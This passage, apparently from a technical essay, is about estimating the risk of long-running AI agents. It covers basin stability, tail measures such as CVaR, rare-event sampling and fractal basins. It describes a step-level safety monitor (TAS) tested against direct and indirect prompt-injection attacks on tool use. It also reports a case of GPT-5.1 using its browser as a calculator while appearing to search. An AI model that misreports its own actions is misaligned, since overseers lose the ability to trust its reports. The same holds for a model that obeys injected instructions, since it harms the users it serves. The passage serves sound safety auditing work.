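This definition doesn't mention basins, so an auditor with enough money could run 300 agents for 60 days each and add up the harm without identifying any regimes. One advantage of this approach is that the auditor doesn't have to recognize a system's final behavior. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2015) points out that basin stability depends on this step, which can be difficult.

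### What splitting by basin still adds

The total is the harm done outside any regime plus, for each regime, the expected number of days there multiplied by the average harm per day. An auditor can measure these parts separately, which is the main benefit of splitting the total. If agents settle within three days, 300 three-day runs are enough to estimate how often each regime occurs. Ten 60-day runs started in each of the three regimes would then give the daily harm and some evidence of how often agents leave. This takes 2,700 agent-days instead of 18,000, and the auditor can study the destructive regime in a sealed test environment without waiting for it to occur by chance.

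Splitting the total also shows which repairs are worth making. In the example, halving the harm of the normal regime would reduce the total by 4%, while halving the probability of the destructive regime would reduce it by 42%.

Basin-weighted risk also prevents the error that comes from multiplying overall averages. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack affects 3% of sessions. During an attack, harmful actions become more likely, recovery becomes harder, and each action reaches further. Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775. Calculating the loss separately for attacked and normal sessions would have accounted for these factors rising together.

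These benefits depend on labels that predict harm. If "normal" covers both a healthy agent and one that is quietly copying customer records, ten long runs in that regime may all be healthy. In that case, splitting risk by regime would give a worse estimate than adding up the harm directly.

### Averages and tails

An agent that did 1.185 units of harm every day would have the same expected harm as the agent in the example. Most operators would much prefer the steady agent, since they could plan for the harm. *Tail measures* describe the worst outcomes separately from the average.

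The simplest is *value at risk*. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that harm stays at or below in at least 95% of runs. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is the average harm in the worst 5% of runs. If q(u) is the harm at quantile u, then at level α

CVaR_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from α to 1

In the example, the worst 5% of runs consist of the 0.5% in the destructive regime and another 4.5% in the wasteful one. The CVaR at 95% is therefore (0.005 × 200 + 0.045 × 1)/0.05 = 20.9 units a day.

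| Level | Value at risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 10.95 |
| 95% | 1 | 20.9 |
| 99% | 1 | 100.5 |

Value at risk misses the destructive regime at all three levels. It would stay the same even if that regime did a million units of harm a day. Nagaraj and Lee found the same weakness in their simulation. As they added safeguards, the 99% value at risk fell below the limit they had set, but CVaR never did, because the remaining catastrophes were rare and caused very large losses.

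CVaR is also higher when copies tend to fail together. With 1,000 independent copies, about ten are destructive in the worst 5% of cases, so the CVaR per copy is about 2.2 units a day. If one shared cause determines the regime of every copy, the CVaR per copy is 20.9. Expected harm is 1.185 per copy in both cases. An operator with many independent copies can therefore estimate total harm well from the average, but the tail matters much more if all the copies could fail at once.

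CVaR is even more sensitive than R to unseen regimes. If an audit misses the destructive regime, its estimate of R falls from 1.185 to 0.19, and its estimate of the 95% CVaR falls from 20.9 to 1. Assigning the regime a probability of 1%, the largest the audit can't rule out, would raise the CVaR to 40.8. An auditor who reports a tail measure without this upper figure could give false reassurance about the worst outcomes, which the measure is supposed to describe.

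### A monitor that limits tail risk

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use a tail measure to decide whether an agent may take its next step. Their system, TAS, works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and TAS samples 200 possible outputs for it.
2. Fixed rules and a second language model give each output a risk score.
3. TAS takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5% of the scores, with more weight on the worst ones.
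4. If this average is within what remains of a risk budget for the whole task, the action goes ahead, and TAS deducts its cost from the budget.
5. Otherwise TAS undoes the step and tries another action. If the retries fail, it ends the task with a safe reply.

Because all steps share one budget, a risky early step leaves less room for later ones. Pan and colleagues tested TAS on four models against attackers who tried to make an agent misuse its tools. The attacks were either direct, with malicious instructions in the user's request, or indirect, with the instructions in material the agent reads.

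| Defense | Successful direct attacks | Successful indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| TAS | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| TAS with a plain average instead of the tail measure | 78.9% | 46.8% |

Nearly all the benefit disappeared with the plain average. This result supports using tail measures, but probably overstates their advantage. The average of 200 scores is never higher than the average of the worst 5%, so a budget chosen for the tail measure is looser when TAS applies it to the plain average. Unless Pan and colleagues also tightened the budget, the comparison can't separate the effect of looking at the tail from the effect of being stricter.

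In another of their tests, removing the extra weight on the worst scores raised the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-4o from 40.4% to 67.5%. This is hard to explain because, under the settings they give, the worst score has only about 5% more weight than the mildest score in the tail, so removing the extra weight should have changed very little.

Task performance without attacks stayed about the same (61.8% with no defense, 63.6% with TAS), and TAS took 2.34 times as much computation. Pan and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 36.7% for GPT-4o on a second benchmark, where 3.9% of attacks succeeded. That rate equals the share of tasks the agent did not complete, and the undefended agent's rate, calculated the same way, is 43.3%. The false-positive rate therefore includes ordinary failures and doesn't measure how often TAS blocks harmless actions.

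These tests involved single tasks under attack, not agents that settle into a regime over weeks. TAS also covers only one step ahead and measures risk scores, not actual harm. Even for that one step, an outcome with a 0.5% probability would be missing from a set of 200 samples more than a third of the time.

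## What breaks as the number of states grows

A system with n on-off variables has 2^n states. The invented agent has three variables and eight states, but 300 variables would give about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of possible texts grows even faster. If a model's vocabulary has V tokens and its context holds T of them, there are V^T possible contexts. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, report that GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10^47 possible ten-token outputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of the same length give 10^500,000 possible contexts, without counting the possible states of the agent's files, stored notes and users.

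A deployed agent has too many possible states to list, so exact methods only work on a much smaller model of the agent. Sampling scales better, because the formula for the standard error of a specified basin's estimated size doesn't include the number of variables.

### What the sampling formula leaves out

The formula applies to a regime that the auditor has already named. A larger system may have many more regimes, each with a smaller share of the starting states, so a sample of the same size will miss more of them. The 70-variable model of T-helper cells, for example, has 68,100 attractors.

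The formula also needs a reference distribution, and treating all states as equally likely stops being sensible as the number of states grows. Nearly every string of 100,000 random tokens is gibberish that no deployed agent will encounter. An auditor who sampled such strings would get a precise estimate that is irrelevant to how the agent behaves in deployment.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show how much the choice matters. Their method, RareTrap, builds 40-token prompts by drawing random numbers and converting them to tokens using a model's embeddings. They measured how often a model's reply reached 20,000 tokens. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability was 54.5% with prompts built from its own embeddings and 0.9% with prompts built from a small Qwen model's. Phi-4-reasoning reached the limit on all 200 prompts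 either way. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues warn that none of these figures estimates how often the behavior occurs in real use.

An alternative is to start from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior with the rates after release. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low (1.7 cases per 100,000 predicted, 35.2 observed), mainly because the test set-up differed from the real one.

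For a long-running agent, the equivalent would be to start from saved copies of deployed agents, including their notes and files. Letting those copies act on real accounts would defeat the purpose of the test. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. When this simulator had access to the original code and past tool results, a judge model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. So realistic starts are possible, at least for whoever holds the logs, usually the operator rather than an outside auditor.

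Realistic starting points don't make rare failures easier to find. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

### What a 0.1% basin costs

Wunderling and colleagues ran 3,569,184,000 simulations in their study of climate tipping points, which was feasible because their model has only five equations. The number is so large mostly because they covered many combinations of warming level and interaction strength. They used only 320 starting states for each combination, which gives a standard error of up to 2.8 percentage points.

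An agent is far more expensive to run. One 15-day run of Akkil and colleagues' simulated town yields one sample of where a town ends up. Its ten agents don't count as ten samples because they affect one another.

Suppose a harmful regime has a basin stability of 0.1%. The table gives the number of independent runs an auditor would need.

| Aim | Runs | Total days of running, at 15 days each |
|---|---|---|
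| A 95% chance of seeing the regime at least once | 3,000 | 45,000 |
| A standard error of 30% of the true value | 11,100 | 167,000 |
| A standard error of 10% of the true value | 99,900 | 1.5 million |

Collecting the data for the first row would take one system 123 years. Three thousand copies could do it in 15 days, so the obstacle is money more than time. A company that has already deployed 3,000 copies will collect the data anyway, but by then about three of its customers will have encountered the harmful regime.

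### Making rare failures less rare

Red-teamers look for inputs that make a model fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. Rare-event sampling is meant to do both, by steering runs toward failure and recording how much it steered them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that statistical physics and computational chemistry have a broad literature on such methods that can be adapted.

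In each round, RareTrap tests 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest replies. It then makes small changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the reply is still long enough, until it again has 1,000. Each round multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, the longest tenth of replies passed 878 tokens in the first round, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. In the last set, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a reply that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling would have found about one such reply in the same number. Eshra and colleagues found that the method agreed with plain sampling in the four settings they checked, and they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these checks covered.

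The method needs access only to the model's replies, but it also needs a score for near misses. Reply length provides one, whereas an event like "the agent deleted the customer database" has no obvious halfway point. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to learn such a score from data, and calls the classical sampling budget for this kind of method "entirely infeasible" for multi-turn conversations.

For runs that last weeks, it seems more natural to split the runs themselves. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a set of half-written texts at checkpoints and group them by how close they seem to the failure. They copy texts in the sparse groups, drop some from the crowded ones, and adjust each text's weight so that every group's total weight stays the same.

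For the agent with the false note, an auditor might start 100 copies, each with a weight of 0.01. By day 5, four of them have written the note. The auditor replaces these four with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.04, so each weighs 0.0008. The auditor also keeps 50 of the healthy agents, which share the other 0.96. If ten of the agents with the note end up stuck and no healthy agent does, the estimated chance of getting stuck is 10 × 0.0008, or 0.8%. Without the copying, the original four would have produced 0.8 stuck agents on average, and often none.

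Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the auditor chooses the groups, but its precision depends on that choice. They tested the method on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, with an event that happens about once in 80,000 stories. Grouping texts first by the model's internal activity and later by toxicity required, in the best case, about half as many samples as plain sampling. When they grouped by toxicity throughout, the method needed 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, presumably because the opening of a story says little about its end. With random groups, it needed more than five times as many.

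An auditor who used this method on agents would have to copy everything, including the files and accounts, and would need an early sign of trouble that actually predicts it. The runs also stay useful if the auditor later widens the definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues loosened their definition of a toxic story, two competing methods gave estimates about 60% too low from the old samples, while most versions of their own method stayed within 3%.

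The largest reported gains come from changing the model. Yang and colleagues adjust a model's weights to make a failure more common, then correct for the change. If the adjusted model produces some failing output 1,000 times as often as the original, that output counts as a thousandth of a failure. For one family of easily checked events with probabilities below 10^-7, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for the training.

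The largest model tested has 2.6 billion parameters, and the method requires access to the weights. The adjusted model may also learn only one of several routes to the failure. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the sample will contain no sign of the error. The correction also becomes unstable over long runs because it multiplies together one factor per token. If every factor were 1.01, the product after 10,000 tokens would be about 10^43.

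All of these experiments concern single replies or short texts. Nobody seems to have used rare-event sampling to measure a regime that takes an agent weeks to settle into. Splitting the runs looks like the best candidate, since it leaves the model unchanged and needs only checkpoints.

### When the shape of the basin matters

The boundary between two basins is *fractal* if zooming in always reveals new folds. Suppose someone knows the starting state only to within an error ε. Schultz and colleagues explain that the share of starting states with an uncertain outcome is then proportional to ε^α. For a smooth boundary, α is 1, so halving the error halves the uncertain share. If α is 0.1, the error must be 1,024 times smaller to halve that share.

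A *riddled* basin is worse because every state in it has states from another basin arbitrarily close by, and these make up a non-negligible share of its surroundings. *Riddled Basins of Attraction in Systems Exhibiting Extreme Events* (2017) reports an α of about 7.5 × 10^-7 in one such system, so knowing the starting state more accurately is practically no help in predicting which attractor the system will reach.

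Schultz and colleagues tested whether sampling still works when basins have fractal boundaries or are riddled. They ran the same simulations with different numbers of decimal digits, since rounding can push a run across a boundary. For a driven pendulum with fractal boundaries, some runs ended in a different attractor when the precision changed, but the basin stability estimates changed little, and most stayed within one standard error of the most precise result. For a map with riddled basins, the estimates varied by up to 50%, with no pattern. They varied less when the starting states lay close to an attractor.

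An agent's text can't be fractal or riddled in the strict sense, because two different texts differ by at least one token and nothing lies between them. But an agent could still be so sensitive that changing one word of a note changes where it ends up. An auditor could look for this as follows:

1. Take pairs of starting states that differ slightly, such as in one sentence of a stored note.
2. Run both many times and count how often the two end in different regimes.
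3. Subtract the stochastic floor, as *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* does.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller differences.

If the excess shrinks in proportion to the difference, the boundary is smooth for practical purposes. A slower decline would suggest something like a fractal boundary, and no decline would suggest something like riddling. Edits to text can only be made so small, so *Chaos in reason* (2026) adds random changes of a fixed size to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. This gives much finer control, but most of the changed prompts don't correspond to any text a user could type.

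A riddled agent would be less of a problem for sampling than the 50% figure suggests, because that error arose when the rounded simulation departed from the true system. An auditor who runs the real agent avoids this mismatch, so the share of runs ending in each regime is still a good estimate. The mismatch returns if the test servers differ from the deployed ones. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate at a lower precision and comparing the change with the sampling error, and an auditor could do the same with two sets of servers. Riddling would be a bigger problem for repairs, because putting an agent close to a healthy state would no longer make recovery likely.

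One can also measure how mixed the basins are without mapping them. Tarigo, Stari and Martí (2024), in *Basin of attraction organization in infinite-dimensional delayed systems*, studied a model of blood-cell regulation whose state, like an agent's, includes its recent history. They picked 100 small regions at random, started 1,000 runs in each, and averaged −Σ p log p over the regions, where p is the share of a region's runs that reach a given attractor. The result is 0 if every region leads to a single attractor, and 0.69 if every region splits evenly between two. The setting with the most attractors had a value near zero, so having many attractors doesn't imply mixed basins. The method took 100,000 runs, which is too many for agents, but a rough version with 20 regions and 20 runs in each might be feasible.

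### Far from the attractor

With 1,000 on-off variables, a random state differs from any given attractor in about 500 of them and almost never in fewer than 400. Random starts therefore almost never test the states near an attractor that small pushes reach.

Tests that push a system away from its attractor and tests that start it from random states can disagree in either direction. For a ring of coupled oscillators, *Basins with tentacles* (2021) found basins with most of their volume in long tentacles far from the attractor. Pushing such a system a little further each time, until it stopped returning, would badly underestimate the basin's size. *Rare but stable* (2026) describes the opposite case in a model of units that both move and synchronize. Random starts almost never reach some of its states, even though those states survive moderate pushes. Their basins end abruptly beyond that range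 and have no tentacles.

The second case is more worrying for an audit, because thousands of runs from ordinary starting points could miss a regime that is hard to leave. Auditors can address this by starting some runs inside suspected regimes, for example by giving an agent the memory of another agent that went wrong elsewhere. This works only for regimes that someone has already thought of, and it doesn't show how likely an agent is to enter them.

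Auditors should also be cautious about reporting strangely shaped basins. *The tentacles landscape* (2026) cites work on packed spheres in which standard numerical methods assigned starting states to the wrong basins, producing fractal-looking patterns that weren't real.

### Memory that never repeats

An agent that adds a line to a log at every step never returns to an earlier state, and neither does a conversation that keeps its full text. A clock in the agent's context alone would prevent this return. Under the strict definition of an attractor, such an agent might have none, however repetitive its behavior becomes.

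A limit on the context window doesn't solve this, because an agent with a short context can still keep an ever-growing store of notes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, distinguishes the length of a task, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether information lasts from one session to the next. The agents in Akkil and colleagues' towns could write new tools and vote to add them, so the list of possible actions could grow too.

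One remedy is to analyze only the discrete part of the harness. Twenty on-off flags and permissions have about a million states, which a laptop can check exactly. The analysis assumes that the language model might do anything the code permits. If no permitted action restores a deleted backup, the backup stays deleted in all 10^500,000 contexts. Akkil and colleagues built their towns with hard limits of this kind. An agent away from the town hall can't vote, whatever it argues, because the software blocks the call. But the analysis doesn't give probabilities, and it misses loops that depend on the model's behavior, such as the false note.

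The other remedy is to look for committed outcomes, which an agent can't leave once it reaches them, as the work on dynamical phenotypes does. Schultz and colleagues note that, in practice, a basin can be the set of states that enter some region and stay there. For example, an auditor can record that an agent has spent its whole budget without describing everything it does afterwards. This is probably the most practical substitute for identifying a full attractor, but the auditor has to choose the outcomes in advance, and the method leaves out regimes that an agent could leave but usually doesn't.

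### Runs that settle after the audit ends

Tacheny acknowledges that 50 steps may be too few to catch slow convergence or late instability. Wunderling and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating more than 20 times the transition time of their slowest component. For an agent that tidies its memory once a week, the same rule would require a run of more than 20 weeks.

Predicting the outcome from the first few days would take much less compute. Akkil and colleagues think this is feasible because their five towns had visibly diverged within a week. However, they noticed this afterwards and didn't make forecasts. Crime rates, an obvious indicator, would have misled them, because the GPT-5-mini town had almost as little crime as the Claude town, but all its agents died.

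Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 agents for three days and an early warning sign flags 5% of them. The auditor continues those 150 to day 60, along with 50 unflagged agents as a check. This takes 20,400 agent-days, compared with 180,000 to run every agent to day 60. The method works well for finding harmful regimes but poorly for ruling them out. Even if all 50 unflagged agents turn out fine, up to 6% of the unflagged group could still go wrong later. Getting that figure below 0.1% would take about 3,000 full-length runs, which saves nothing over running every agent to day 60.

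Early signs can also lose their value. Chen and colleagues find that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so developers and evaluators increasingly score individual steps. They warn that both groups' scoring may rest on the same assumptions about what progress looks like. An agent trained to score well on such signs could look healthy whether or not it is.

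### Labels that hide a difference

In the invented example, the "backlog" label covered both agents about to recover and agents stuck for good. In a real example, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. A log that recorded only "used the browser" would have grouped these cases with genuine searches.

An auditor can split a label whenever runs that share it go on to behave differently. Each split requires more data, because a chain with 20 labels has 400 transition probabilities to estimate and one with 40 labels has 1,600. Splitting also works only if the log contains the information that distinguishes the cases. Williams and colleagues used a language model to search the full conversations for new kinds of misbehavior, and report that this would have caught the calculator trick before release. This result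 is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior, identified in hindsight.

### A rule that keeps changing

A basin is defined for a particular update rule, and a deployed agent's rule soon changes. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more within one model's lifetime than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The agent's environment changes too. Akkil and colleagues' agents read live news and weather, which the researchers say makes it impossible to trace the agents' behavior cleanly to any one internal loop. They can switch off the live data to make runs repeatable, but those runs are then less like a deployment.

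The only real remedy is to audit again after each change. Saved starting states make this easier, since the auditor can run the new version from the same ones. Rare regimes still require many runs. An auditor would need about 23,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that a regime's probability had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the operator updates the agent every month, each version will be replaced before a 60-day audit of it is finished. It would then make more sense to check for large changes in common regimes after every update and rely on hard limits in the harness for the rare ones.

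### Many agents at once

If each agent can be in one of three regimes, ten agents have 59,049 joint regimes and 100 agents have about 5 × 10^47. When the agents are interchangeable, the auditor can count how many are in each regime and ignore which ones they are. This leaves 66 combinations for ten agents and 5,151 for 100.

That is an enormous saving, but it assumes that it doesn't matter which agent is stuck. Suppose 99 agents take their instructions from one coordinator. One stuck agent is a minor nuisance if it is one of the 99 but a serious problem if it is the coordinator, and the count is the same either way. Giving the coordinator its own label fixes this and raises the number of combinations only to 15,150. But the auditor has to know the group's structure to do this, and nobody may know it if the group includes other companies' agents.
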